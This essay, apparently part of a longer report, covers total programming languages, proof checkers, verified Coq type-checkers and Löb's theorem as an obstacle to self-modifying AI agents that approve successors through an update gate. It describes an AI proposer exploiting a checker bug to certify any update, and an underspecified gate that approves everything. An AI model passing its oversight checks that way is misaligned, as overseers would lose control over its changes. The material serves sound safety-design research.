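Even when a language can express a function, the program for it may be awkward to write or slow to run. Turner is confident that his language omits no function that programmers need, but he calls it an open question whether it offers all the algorithms they need. He estimates that around 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey his rule that a function may call itself only on a component of its input. He bases this figure on his experience with examples, not on a count. He conjectures that programmers can recode all the others, without loss of speed, by introducing an intermediate data structure.

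Quicksort is his main example. It takes the first item of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts the two parts in the same way:

```
qsort []      = []
qsort (x : r) = qsort (smaller x r) ++ [x]
                ++ qsort (larger x r)
```

The `++` joins lists. The rule forbids this definition because `smaller x r` is a newly built list and not a component of the input. Turner's replacement is treesort. It inserts the items one by one into a tree, with smaller items to the left of each node and larger ones to the right, and then reads the tree from left to right:

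```
flatten Leaf         = []
flatten (Node a x b) = flatten a ++ [x]
                       ++ flatten b
```

The subtrees a and b are components of the tree, so the rule allows both calls. On the list 3, 1, 4, 2, quicksort compares 3 with each other item and then 1 with 2. Treesort makes the same four comparisons while it inserts the items. Turner notes that every version of quicksort has a matching treesort that makes the same comparisons.

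His recoding of fast exponentiation works through the binary digits of the exponent, lowest digit first:

```
pow x []        = 1
pow x (On  : y) = x * pow (x * x) y
pow x (Off : y) = pow (x * x) y
```

The binary digits of the exponent 13, lowest first, are On, Off, On, On, so the program multiplies x, x^4 and x^8, and it needs four rounds instead of thirteen. An exponent of one million takes twenty rounds. The saving depends on how the language stores numbers, and Turner assumes a built-in function that returns the digits. A program that had to find them by counting up to the exponent would lose the saving.

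Turner found Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor hard to express naturally. The algorithm replaces the pair (m, n) with (n, m mod n) until the second number is zero. From (48, 18) it goes to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. A remainder is smaller than the number it replaces but is not a component of it. Turner's general device for such cases, counting down from a known limit on the number of steps, does work here:

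```
gcd m n = go (n+1) m n

go 0     m n = m
go (k+1) m n = if n == 0 then m
               else go k n (m mod n)
```

The second number falls by at least one at each call, so n + 1 calls are always enough. For 48 and 18, the counter starts at 19, but the program makes only four calls. The counter adds one subtraction per call.

The compiler checks that `go` halts, but not that n + 1 is a large enough limit. If the limit were too small, the program would return a wrong answer instead of continuing to run. The program never reaches the line for `go 0`, but only a separate proof can establish that.

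Sometimes a programmer needs a mathematical theorem to find the limit on a search. The sieve of Eratosthenes produces the primes as codata, so it must reach each next prime after finitely many steps. Turner reports that the programmer has to build in a bound on the distance from one prime to the next. One such bound comes from Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1852 proof that there is always a prime between n and 2n.

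According to *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, this difficulty is general. Suppose a programmer translates a halting program into a total language through steps that each provably preserve what it computes. Together, the steps prove that the two programs are equivalent. The new program halts because every program in its language does, so the original must halt too. Translating a program this way is therefore at least as hard as proving that it halts, and no automatic translator can do it for every program.

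### Blum's size theorem

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that a total language can also make programs much longer. Let g be any computable function, such as g(s) = 2^s. Any total language that can express ordinary functions on numbers can express some function f whose programs in that language all have more than g(s) characters, where s is the length of f's shortest program in a Turing-complete language.

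The proof applies the diagonal argument to only the first part of the list. Let g be an increasing function, pick a number m, and define

```
f i = if length (program i) <= g m
      then u i i + 1
      else 0
```

Here `program i` is the text of program i in the total language, and u runs that language's programs as before. By the diagonal argument, f differs from every program of at most g(m) characters, so any program for f in the total language must be longer than that. Such a program exists. Only finitely many programs are short enough to pass the test, so f is nonzero on only finitely many inputs, and a program can list those values in a table.

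In a Turing-complete language, the program consists of the definition above, the text of u and g, and the digits of m. If everything except the digits takes 10,000 characters and m is 20,000, the program has 10,005 characters, which is fewer than m. With g(s) = 2^s, the shortest program in the total language has more than 2^20,000 characters, too many to fit in the observable universe.

Since g can be any computable function, there is no computable limit on how much longer programs may become. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* illustrates the cause with a much weaker language, whose programs are only finite tables of inputs and results. A few lines of C can add one to any number below 10^100, but the table would need 10^100 entries. If a restricted language cannot express the pattern behind a function, the programmer must write out the cases separately.

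Robert Harper, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew attention to the theorem in 2014. In his reading, a program in a total language has to contain the argument that it terminates, whereas in a Turing-complete language the programmer can keep that argument outside the code. Some termination arguments are very long, and so are the total programs that contain them. His example is the Collatz problem, which starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. A program that counts the steps takes a few lines in a Turing-complete language. When Harper wrote, mathematicians had failed for decades to prove that it always halts, and he expected that any proof would be "quite nasty."

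Coquand found a useful example of the same effect in a proof of Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. The proof requires a short program that searches all the theorems of a system for one of a certain form. The program can be short because its length does not depend on how long the search takes. It runs only under the assumption that such a theorem exists, so the search ends. A total version would have to calculate in advance how far to search.

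Harper concedes that Blum's theorem guarantees only that some bad case exists, and that it may never arise in practice. No one would want the function f in the proof. But he argues that the greatest common divisor is already painful to program in System T, and that the recoded version is slower because it has a hidden timer that counts down by ones. The version above suggests that the extra work can be small. It needs two extra lines and one subtraction per call, if the language has a built-in remainder operation and stores numbers in binary.

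A program with a known time limit also avoids the blow-up in Blum's theorem. A programmer can write a total version of it by combining a step-by-step interpreter for the Turing-complete language, the text of the original program and a formula for the number of steps it needs. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the total version is much longer than the original only if the formula is. In Blum's example the formula has to be long, because the short program calls u, and no short expression in the total language can bound the time u takes. A short formula is enough for a program whose running time is, for example, at most the cube of its input's length.

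Harper got around Blum's theorem by keeping the termination proof beside the code, as he and his colleagues did in the proof assistant NuPRL. An update with a certificate works the same way, so the new code can be a short program in a Turing-complete language, and its termination proof does not slow it down. But the proof still has to exist, and it can be long. A machine can recognize valid pairs of program and proof, so these pairs amount to a total language. Blum's theorem therefore applies to their combined length, and the diagonal argument shows that some total functions have no valid pair. A checker that requires termination proofs will reject every program for those functions.

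### What a proof checker computes

The main loop of a checker that reads a certificate as a list of formulas is short:

```
check old []       = true
check old (f : fs) =
    (axiom f or follows f old)
    and check (f : old) fs
```

The list `old` holds the lines that have already passed. The function `axiom` compares a formula with a fixed set of patterns by recursion on the formula's parts. The function `follows` searches `old` for two lines of the form g and "g implies f", which together imply f. Other rules replace a variable with an expression, which also takes one pass through the formula. Every recursion is on a component of the input, and no function has to return another function. The checker is therefore primitive recursive and uses very little of System T.

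The running time is also modest. For a certificate of n lines with at most s symbols each, searching through earlier lines takes at most about n³ × s steps, or 10^11 steps for a thousand lines of a hundred symbols. If each line lists the earlier lines it depends on, the checker needs only a few million steps. Real certificates can be far longer, but the number of steps is still a simple function of their length.

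Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, describes a proof checker built entirely from primitive recursive functions. The proofs are in a simple arithmetic with fourteen kinds of axiom, three rules, and no "for all" or "there exists". The checker takes a number that encodes a proof and returns the code of the formula proved. If the number does not encode a valid proof, the checker returns the code of the harmless formula "0 = 0". Claude wrote all of the project's roughly 50,000 lines of Agda.

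This checker would be impractical. Its recursion goes down one number at a time, but the codes for a proof's parts may be much smaller than the code for the whole proof, so the checker has to pass along a table of all earlier results. A checker that works directly on lists and trees, like the one above, doesn't need the table.

The project also shows that writing a checker in a weak language does not guarantee that the checker is sound. The first specification required the checker to recognize every real proof, but did not require that everything it recognized be provable. Claude used this specification to derive a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem and had a trivial proof, but did not notice that the statement meant something else. A gate that approved every update would satisfy a specification of this kind, so the engineers have to state soundness explicitly and prove it.

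Working theorem provers also rely on weak languages. *Foundations* (2020) notes that the prover NQTHM and its successor ACL2 use logics similar to primitive recursive arithmetic, although a later extension made ACL2 slightly stronger than first-order arithmetic. Gödel's theorems also depend on proof checking being simple. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* gives a machine-checked proof that arithmetic can represent every primitive recursive function. Proof checking is one of these functions, so arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs.

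The host language can be much weaker than the logic of the certificates. Second-order arithmetic proves that the Goodstein function is total. No System T program can compute it, but a checker written in System T can read the proof and confirm every line, because it handles the function's name only as a symbol. It can check proofs in set theory too, because it can also recognize those axioms by their form.

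All this holds only if certificates spell out their calculations. To prove in this format that A(4, 1) = 65,533, the proposer has to write out the steps of the calculation or prove a shortcut, so the certificate's length reflects the work. In a dependent type theory, a certificate of a few symbols can prove the same equation, and the type-checker has to evaluate both sides to decide whether they are convertible. Since the certificate can contain `ack`, no primitive recursive function of its length bounds the time the type-checker may need.

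## Can such a language interpret or type-check itself?

A strongly normalizing language cannot interpret all of its own programs when they are given as plain text. It can type-check all of them if its types do not depend on values. With dependent types, it cannot fully type-check itself, because the type-checker has to run parts of the programs it checks. Researchers have still built self-interpreters in strongly normalizing languages by changing what counts as a program's code.

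### Typed codes in System F-omega

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) constructed a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a strongly normalizing language that extends System F with functions from types to types. Many computer scientists, Turner among them, had taken the diagonal argument to rule out any self-interpreter in a language where every program halts, but that argument assumes that a program's code is a number.

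"Self-interpreter" can mean two kinds of program. Érdi's 2015 slides, also titled *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, illustrate both with the text "3 + 5". An unquoter turns this text into the program 3 + 5, which evaluates to 8, while a reducer turns it into the text "8". Brown and Palsberg built an unquoter. They require every code to be in normal form and different programs to have different codes. The first requirement rules out using every program as its own code, because some programs, such as 3 + 5, are not in normal form.

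Their simplest codes block evaluation by placing a marker, m, in front of every function that the program calls:

```
same x = x

program      not true
its code     c m = (m not) true
unquoter     unquote c = c same
```

Because m is a variable without a definition, no step applies to `(m not) true`, so the code is in normal form. The unquoter supplies `same` for m. This gives `(same not) true`, which evaluates to `not true`, the original program. The full construction also marks the calls inside the definition of `not`.

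The code of a program of type A has type Exp A, which stands for M → A, where M is the type of the marker. So a program that returns a truth value and a program that maps numbers to numbers have codes of different types.

These codes are useful only for unquoting, but Brown and Palsberg's main construction supports more operations. It uses four markers, one for each way of building a program in F-omega, and an operation on its codes supplies a function for each marker. All four functions return numbers when the operation measures a program's size, and each rebuilds its part of the program when the operation unquotes it. Another operation tests whether a program is in normal form.

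The diagonal argument now needs a program like this one:

```
d x y = (unquote x) x
```

The unused argument y serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the version with numbers. Let c be the code of d. Then `d c` is a function that ignores y and returns `(unquote c) c`, which is `d c` again. The normal form of `d c` would therefore have to contain itself as a part, which is impossible for a finite text.

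Typing prevents this. In `(unquote x) x`, x is the code of a function, so it must have type Exp (A → B), and it is also that function's argument, so it must have type A. Then A would equal Exp (A → B) and contain itself, just as in the looping program `self self`. This argument is only a sketch, because F-omega does allow some forms of self-application. But `d c` still cannot have a type, because it would then have a normal form, which is impossible.

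### A self-interpreter that does no work

Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, noticed that almost any total language with numbers and pairs can meet Brown and Palsberg's requirements. In his construction for System T, a program's code is a pair containing the number of the program's text and the program's normal form. If the text "3 + 5" has the number 417, the code of 3 + 5 is (417, 8), and the unquoter returns the second item, 8. Different programs have different numbers, so their codes differ, and each code is in normal form.

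The unquoter only returns the stored value, because whoever made the code has already run the program. Bauer wrote that he had "abused" the definition, and asked for a better one that would capture the good structure of Brown and Palsberg's codes. A commenter on his post, András Kovács, added that nothing inside the language shows that the number belongs to the value. An untrusted proposer could send the pair (417, 9), which has the same type as (417, 8), and the unquoter would return 9.

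Reducers allow the same trick. In *A Study In Meta*, a master's thesis on self-interpreters, Verkleij (2021) stores the code of a program's normal form next to the program's own code, so the reducer only has to look it up. Verkleij concludes that either the definition of a reducer is faulty or having one shows little about a language. *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (Brown and Palsberg, 2017) presents a reducer that does evaluate the program, but it is for an extension of F-omega with recursive types, in which programs can loop.

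Another comment on Bauer's post is that, if types are read as statements, the unquoter's type, Exp A → A, looks like the claim that every statement with a coded proof is true, and so like a proof that the language is consistent. *Löb's Theorem*, a paper on self-reference in Agda, notes that total languages in which Löb's theorem holds cannot have self-interpreters. Brown and Palsberg's simplest codes avoid the conflict because Exp A is true exactly when A is, rather than meaning "A has a proof". Exp A is the type M → A, and any value of type A gives a member of it, the function that ignores the marker and returns that value. The unquoter therefore proves only that A implies A.

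### Programs that arrive as text

A proposed update arrives as a file, and a file has the same type whatever program it contains. Verkleij generalizes a proof by Bauer that a strongly normalizing language has no unquoter if all codes share one type. Suppose there were one, and define

```
n x = succ ((unquote x) x)
```

This definition type-checks because x can now be both a code and an argument. If c is the code of n, then `(unquote c) c` equals `n c`, which equals `succ ((unquote c) c)`, so some number would be its own successor. Bauer also showed that codes must be at least as complex as the programs they stand for, measured by how deeply the arrows in their types are nested. So no single format is enough for all programs, even if codes don't have to be numbers.

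Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, proved a similar result for reducers that check types themselves. They point out that practical interpreters, such as the one for Haskell, receive text and report an error if it is ill-typed. Their `interp` takes the number of any text. If the text is a well-typed program of F-omega, `interp` returns the number of its normal form, and otherwise it returns a fixed error value. They also assume a function `apply x y`, which returns the number of the text that applies program x to the number y. In practice this is little more than joining two pieces of source code. Then one can write

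```
p x y = interp (apply x x)
```

`p` type-checks because `x` is only a number. Let `k` be the number of `p`'s text. By definition, `p k` is a function that ignores `y` and returns the number of the normal form of `p k`. That normal form would have to contain its own number, written out in full. Under any ordinary numbering, a text's number is larger than any number written out inside it, so no such text exists, and F-omega cannot express `interp`.

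As Ding and Zhang emphasize, this does not contradict Brown and Palsberg, who assume that someone checks a program's type outside the language before making its code. Ding and Zhang put this check inside the interpreter, so `interp` has to handle an ill-typed self-application as input.

A gate that reads files from an untrusted proposer is in the situation Ding and Zhang describe. It could use Brown and Palsberg's codes only if a trusted program outside the language first type-checked the new code and then built the typed code. That program would be part of the gate, so its correctness would matter as much as that of the rest. A gate written in a total language therefore cannot be guaranteed to run every program in that language to the end, though a gate that reads certificates does not need to.

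If the gate does need to run such programs, for instance to test them, it can use fuel, which is a limit on the number of evaluation steps. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) built a reducer for System T in System T itself. It takes a program's code and an amount of fuel, and returns the code of the program's normal form if the fuel covers the steps needed. The reducer is 336 kibibytes, and Brown generated it with a shorter program in another language.

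No System T program can calculate from a program's code how much fuel is enough. If one could, combining it with the reducer would give a reducer that needs no fuel, which Bauer proved impossible for System T when codes are numbers. Brown also requires the reducer to give the same answer for every amount of fuel larger than one that is enough. Without this condition, a designer could define the "fuel needed" as the code of the answer, and the reducer could return its fuel.

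### Turning functions into code

Unquoting turns code into a function. A program that modifies itself might also need to do the reverse and get the code of one of its own functions. An ordinary total language offers no way to do this, because a function can only be called.

*Upon This Quote I Will Build My Church Thesis* adds such an operation to Martin-Löf type theory, the dependent type theory that underlies Agda, Coq and Lean. The operation, called `quote` here, takes a function f from numbers to numbers and returns the number of a program that computes f. A second operation takes f and an input n and returns how many steps that program needs on n. A third returns a proof that the program gives the same result as f after that many steps. The paper shows that the extended theory is still consistent and strongly normalizing, and all its proofs have been checked in Coq. It had been an open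 question whether such an extension was possible.

The main difficulty is that the type-checker treats convertible terms as equal, so `quote` has to give them the same code. Suppose addition is defined by recursion on its left argument, and take three functions:

```
f n = n
g n = 0 + n
h n = n + 0
```

The term `0 + n` evaluates to `n`, so f and g are convertible, but their texts differ. To give them the same code, the paper's `quote` first evaluates the function to its normal form and then returns the number of that form. If the function still contains variables without values, `quote` waits until they have them.

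The function h returns the same results as f, but `n + 0` does not evaluate to `n` while n is unknown, so the two functions have different normal forms and therefore different codes. Many mathematicians assume function extensionality, the principle that functions with the same results are equal. In this theory, that principle would make the codes of f and h equal, which is a contradiction. The theory is also incompatible with classical logic, so certificates in it could not use every method of ordinary mathematics.

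The diagonal argument does not apply to `quote`, because the operation that counts steps takes a function, not a number. Building the diagonal function would require running program number x for any x, and nothing in the theory provides enough steps for that. As with Brown and Palsberg's codes, the operations start from functions that have already passed the type-checker, so they would help a system reason about its own parts but not judge a file from outside.

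### Type-checking without running the program

A type-checker has an easier job than an interpreter if types do not mention values. The core of one for System T takes three lines:

```
typeof g (Var i)   = lookup i g
typeof g (Fun a t) = arrow a (typeof (a : g) t)
typeof g (App s t) = result (typeof g s)
                            (typeof g t)
```

Here g lists the types of the variables in use. The second line handles a function definition with an argument of type a, and `arrow` builds the function's type. The third line handles a call. `result` returns b if s has type a → b and t has type a, and an error otherwise. The constants of System T need a few more lines of the same kind.

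The type-checker calls itself only on components of the program it is checking, so its definition satisfies Turner's rule. It never evaluates any part of the program, so it can check a program of a few dozen symbols almost immediately, even if that program computes an astronomically large value of Ackermann's function.

F-omega requires slightly more work, because its types can contain function calls. If `Twice A` stands for the type `A & A`, the type-checker has to evaluate `Twice nat` before comparing it with `nat & nat`. But these functions on types form a simply typed language of their own, as Verkleij notes, and evaluation in it always ends. The number of steps is at most a tower of powers whose height depends on the size of the type. F-omega can easily compute that limit, so it can express its own type-checker. Ding and Zhang's interpreter is therefore impossible because of the evaluation,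 not the type-checking.

### The diagonal argument against deciding conversion

With dependent types, the type-checker must also decide conversion, which requires running programs. Chapman's *Type checking and normalisation* (2008) describes a type-checker as the heart of any implementation of type theory, and a normalizer, which computes normal forms, as the heart of the type-checker.

In 2010 an Agda user suggested on the language's mailing list that somebody write a provably terminating Agda compiler in Agda. Benja Fallenstein, who later co-wrote the MIRI paper on self-modifying agents, replied in *Pie in the sky* (2010) that this was not trivial, because an Agda type-checker has to normalize arbitrary Agda code. The discussion produced a short impossibility argument that applies to any strongly normalizing, dependently typed language that can handle its own programs as data.

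Suppose the language could express a function `conv` that takes the codes of two well-typed terms and correctly decides whether they are convertible. Let `apply x y` again be the code of program x applied to the number y, and let `zero` be the code of the term 0. Then define

```
d x = if conv (apply x x) zero
      then 1 else 0
```

d(x) is 1 if program x, applied to its own code, converts to 0, and 0 otherwise. Let k be the code of d. Then `d k` is a well-typed term for a number, so its evaluation must end, and by the definition of d the result is 0 or 1.

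- If `d k` evaluates to 0, it converts to 0. Then `conv` answers yes, and `d k` evaluates to 1.
- If `d k` evaluates to 1, it does not convert to 0. Then `conv` answers no, and `d k` evaluates to 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so the language cannot express `conv`.

The language cannot express a type-checker that gives the right answer about all the language's programs, because such a type-checker could be used to define `conv`, which the language cannot express. In these languages, a standard term called `refl` proves that 0 = 0. The type-checker accepts `refl` as a proof of "t = 0" exactly when t converts to 0, so running it on `refl` and "t = 0" would decide whether t converts to 0.

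An early version of the argument used a program whose definition mentioned its own code. Nils Anders Danielsson, one of Agda's developers, objected that Agda's termination check would reject such a program, because it refers to itself without getting closer to finishing. In *Agda in Agda* (2010), Fallenstein avoided this objection by making the code an argument, as in d above. The definition of d contains no recursive call, and the self-reference arises only when someone applies d to k.

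The argument requires all codes to have one type, so that x can be any program. For typed codes like Brown and Palsberg's, Greg Brown lists as an open problem whether any consistent dependently typed language has a self-reducer. A positive answer would not help a gate that reads text files.

The argument also allows a type-checker that sometimes stops without an answer. McBride (2011), in the message *Agda running in the browser*, mentions writing a type-checker in Agda for a language in which the type of all types is itself a type. Programs in that language can loop, so its type-checker can loop too, but a user can run McBride's version for a chosen number of steps. In another message, Fallenstein observes that an interpreter with a step limit cannot run a copy of itself up to the same limit, because the outer copy runs out of steps before the inner one does. A compiler might still compile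 itself, because it only has to perform the evaluations needed to check its own source, and these may be quite short. It would stop without an answer on the diagonal program d.

### Using a stronger language

A total language can contain the complete type-checker of a weaker one. Fallenstein saw no similar objection to a hierarchy of total languages, each able to evaluate the one below. *Decidability of Conversion for Type Theory in Type Theory* (Abel, Öhman and Vezzosi, 2018) provides one step of such a hierarchy, using Agda to prove that conversion is decidable for a smaller dependent type theory. Since a proof in Agda is also a program, this proof contains a method for deciding each case.

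In the 1990s, Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner wrote a type-checker for the calculus of constructions, the core of Coq, and proved in Coq that it is correct. Their paper, *Coq in Coq*, describes the work. At first they assumed strong normalization as an axiom. They later proved it, which to their knowledge nobody had done before on a computer for this language. Coq then generated a working program in OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, from the proof that type-checking is decidable.

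A total language can accept such a type-checker because of how they define strong normalization. A term is strongly normalizing if every term it can become in one step is strongly normalizing. A proof that a term t is strongly normalizing therefore contains, as components, proofs for each of those next terms. Whenever the type-checker takes a step of evaluation, it can pass on the matching component of the proof, so the recursion is on a component of an input, as Turner's rule requires. The proof serves the same purpose as a limit on the number of steps, but it always allows enough steps and nobody has to calculate it.

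Barras and Werner could prove in Coq that the calculus of constructions is strongly normalizing because Coq is much stronger. It adds general data types and an unlimited series of larger and larger types of types. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they could not prove in Coq that the whole of Coq is strongly normalizing.

### A type-checker for Coq, in Coq

Coq has a small central program, the kernel, that type-checks every definition and proof. The theory behind it has been stable for decades, but the kernel is complicated, and people have found an average of one critical bug in it per year. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) describes a bug in the code that handled a certain kind of local definition. For some time, that code omitted a substitution, which made it possible to prove a contradiction.

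They consider it very unlikely that anyone would run into such a bug by accident, but a malicious developer could use one to produce a fake proof that is very hard to detect. The second risk matters more for a gate, because an AI system that searches for any certificate the gate will accept could find such a bug without looking for it. It could then use a proof of a contradiction to certify any update.

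Sozeau and colleagues therefore wrote a new type-checker for Coq's core language in Coq and proved it correct. This was part of MetaCoq (now MetaRocq), a project that represents Coq's programs as data inside Coq. They first wrote the typing and evaluation rules, which take a few pages, and then proved that the type-checker follows them. In 2020 the whole project had more than 50,000 lines.

They avoid the diagonal argument by assuming, as an axiom, that every well-typed term is strongly normalizing. The type-checker decides conversion by recursion on the proofs that the axiom supplies, as Barras and Werner's definition allows. An axiom has no definition to compute with, so if someone runs the type-checker inside Coq, evaluation gets stuck as soon as it needs the contents of one of these proofs. The program d, built from this type-checker, would get stuck too and never reach 0 or 1, so no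 contradiction follows.

To run the type-checker in practice, one has to translate it into another language. Coq's extraction feature deletes the proofs, which serve only to justify the recursion, and turns the rest into OCaml code. OCaml does not restrict recursion, so the resulting program doesn't get stuck. It halts on every well-typed input if the axiom is true. If the axiom were false, the program might run forever on some input, but the more serious problem would be that the argument for the consistency of Coq's logic had failed.

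The 2020 version also assumed several other facts about the rules, such as that evaluation never changes a term's type and that Coq's textual test for recursive definitions works as intended. It proved that the type-checker is sound, meaning that every term it accepts has the claimed type. Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, added a proof of completeness, meaning that the type-checker also accepts every term the rules allow. The checker therefore accepts every valid certificate, but a safe change may have no certificate.

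Work on the completeness proof exposed a bug in Coq's official type-checker, which wrongly rejected some valid terms. Coq's developers fixed it in version 8.14. A bug like this could make a gate block a safe update, but it would not let an unsafe one through.

The verified type-checker does not cover everything in the official kernel. The 2024 version leaves out three features:

- the module system, which organizes large developments;
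- template polymorphism, an older way of letting one data type work at several levels of the series of types of types;
- eta-conversion, a rule that treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x and returns f x.

A proof that relies on any of these still depends on unverified code.

Extraction can also introduce errors. During the 2020 work, Coq's existing extraction feature turned the verified type-checker into OCaml code with type errors. Both papers therefore include a verified version of the step that deletes types and proofs. In 2024, Sozeau and colleagues still described a fully verified extraction of the type-checker as future work.

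"Coq Coq Correct!" describes its verified type-checker for Coq as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. Before, users of Coq had to trust a large program that changes with every release. With the verified type-checker, they would have to trust a few pages of rules and the assumption that these rules are strongly normalizing. Logicians can study that assumption with pen and paper or in a stronger theory, and it does not change when programmers rewrite the type-checker to make it faster.

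## Can the checker approve a successor that relies on the same logic?

Users of a verified checker still have to trust the logic it relies on. The same problem arises when an AI system proposes a successor that will itself act on proofs. If the checker requires a proof that everything the successor will ever prove is true, it cannot approve a successor that uses the same logic, as long as the logic is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic. It can approve one if the engineers require less, such as a proof that the successor will act only on valid certificates.

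Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. Yudkowsky's post announcing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why they studied proofs. If a system rewrites itself many times, a separate risk of disaster at each rewrite adds up. A billion changes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, would carry about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. With proofs the risk does not build up, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem. Yudkowsky valued the difficulty as a precise example of how standard methods fail when a system reasons about itself, and did not claim that it would stop anyone from building AI.

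### Löb's theorem

Let T be a logic that includes ordinary arithmetic. Since a machine can check T's proofs, T can express the statement "T proves P", which logicians write as □P. T's proofs are reliable if "if □P, then P" holds for every statement P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves "if □P, then P" only for those statements P that T already proves.

The argument uses three facts:

- If T proves X, then T proves □X, because T can verify the proof.
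- T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y, because one can join the two proofs.
- T proves that if □X, then □□X. This is the first fact again, proved inside T.

It also needs a statement L that means "if T proves L, then P". L can refer to itself for the same reason that someone can apply a program to its own code. Now suppose that T proves □P → P:

```
1.  L  -> (□L -> P)       meaning of L
2.  □L -> (□□L -> □P)     from 1, by the first
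                          and second facts
3.  □L -> □□L             third fact
4.  □L -> □P              from 2 and 3
5.  □P -> P               the supposition
6.  □L -> P               from 4 and 5
7.  L                     because L means line 6
8.  □L                    from 7, by the first fact
9.  P                     from 6 and 8
```

So T proves P. If P is "0 = 1", line 5 means that T does not prove a contradiction. A logic that proves this about itself also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so capping the length of certificates does not by itself remove the difficulty.

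### Two agents with the same logic

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with two parts. A clever but untrusted part suggests an action, together with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. A simple part checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof is invalid. The agent treats replacing its own program like any other action.

Suppose agent A frees up storage by deleting files. It may delete a file only with a certificate in T that the deletion is safe, meaning that another copy of the file exists. A now proposes to replace itself with B, which finds proofs faster but has the same checker and the same logic. To approve B, A needs a proof in T of line 3, for every action x:

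```
1.  B does x      ->  □(x is safe)
2.  □(x is safe)  ->  x is safe
3.  B does x      ->  x is safe
```

A can prove line 1 by reading B's code, because B acts only when its checker has accepted a certificate. Line 3 would follow from lines 1 and 2. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a given x only if T proves that x is safe. To prove line 2 for every x, T would have to prove that every deletion is safe, including deleting the only copy of a file. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would have to prove that no action is ever worse than the default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

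If B sent A the certificate for any single deletion, A could check the proof and agree that the deletion was safe. But A has to approve all of B's proofs before B has found them. If A could instead predict each of B's actions, it would have little use for a successor that reasons better.

The problem also affects an agent that never modifies itself, since continuing to run amounts to having an identical successor. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* pointed out that an agent acting only on proofs could not justify staying switched on, because it could not prove that its later actions would be no worse than doing nothing.

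One solution is to give A a stronger logic than B. Let T0 be an ordinary logic, and let T1 be T0 with extra axioms saying that whatever T0 proves is true. Let T2 add the same axioms about T1, and so on:

```
agent   logic   can approve successors using
A       T2      T1 or T0
B       T1      T0
C       T0      none of these
```

A can prove line 2 for B, because the box now refers to proofs in T1, which T2's axioms cover. B can do the same for C, but C cannot approve a successor in this way. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts at T7, with ZFC (the standard set theory) as T0, and can rewrite itself seven times.

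Starting with a higher-level logic delays the end of the sequence but doesn't prevent it. Even an agent whose logic is above all the finite levels must give its successor a particular lower level, and logicians have proved that no such descent can go on forever. Later agents can also prove fewer theorems. If T0 is first-order arithmetic, T1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero but T0 cannot, so C would refuse some certificates that A and B accept.

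### The agent that never presses the button

Engineers could try to add the missing step as an axiom, by building a logic that includes the statement "whatever this logic proves is true". By Löb's theorem, such a logic proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares show how this could affect behavior with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that somebody press a certain button at some time. At each moment, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

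An agent that uses ZFC presses the button immediately because it cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, and so cannot justify waiting. The obstacle that prevents safe rewrites therefore also prevents the mistake of waiting, and a good solution has to allow the rewrites without also allowing that mistake.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, has the same problem in two forms. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it cannot approve another Gödel machine that uses the same logic. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than making no change. If its logic were inconsistent, its future self could "prove" anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite would do better.

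The button argument does not depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares mention a system that used probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem and turned out to have almost the same paradox. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. It covers several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. Such results may suit AI systems that weigh probabilities, but a checker that reads certificates needs a solution within logic.

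### Bak's proposal

Bak, who proposed strongly normalizing agents in response to this research, objected that MIRI's papers assumed a logic at least as strong as first-order arithmetic and gave no reason for the choice, although the choice leads directly to the obstacle. His alternative was a population of agents that all trust one consistent system and therefore trust each other's proofs. He set three conditions for such a system:

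1. It has "the strong normalisation property, and therefore, is consistent".
2. It "can prove its own consistency".
3. It is practical enough for everyday programming, and so eventually for building the agents.

He added about the second condition, "It is not yet clear to me whether (2) is actually necessary." His candidates included System T, System F, the calculus of constructions and languages based on Turner's work.

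In its strongest form, the proposal bases trust on the language, so agents do not have to establish it again for each successor. People prove once, outside the system, that every program in the language L halts, and conclude that L is consistent. An agent can then accept any statement with a proof in L, whoever wrote the proof, because the type-checker gives the same answer for everyone. Each successor inherits everything its predecessor accepted. Its program must also score at least as high as the present one by the present agent's measure of value.

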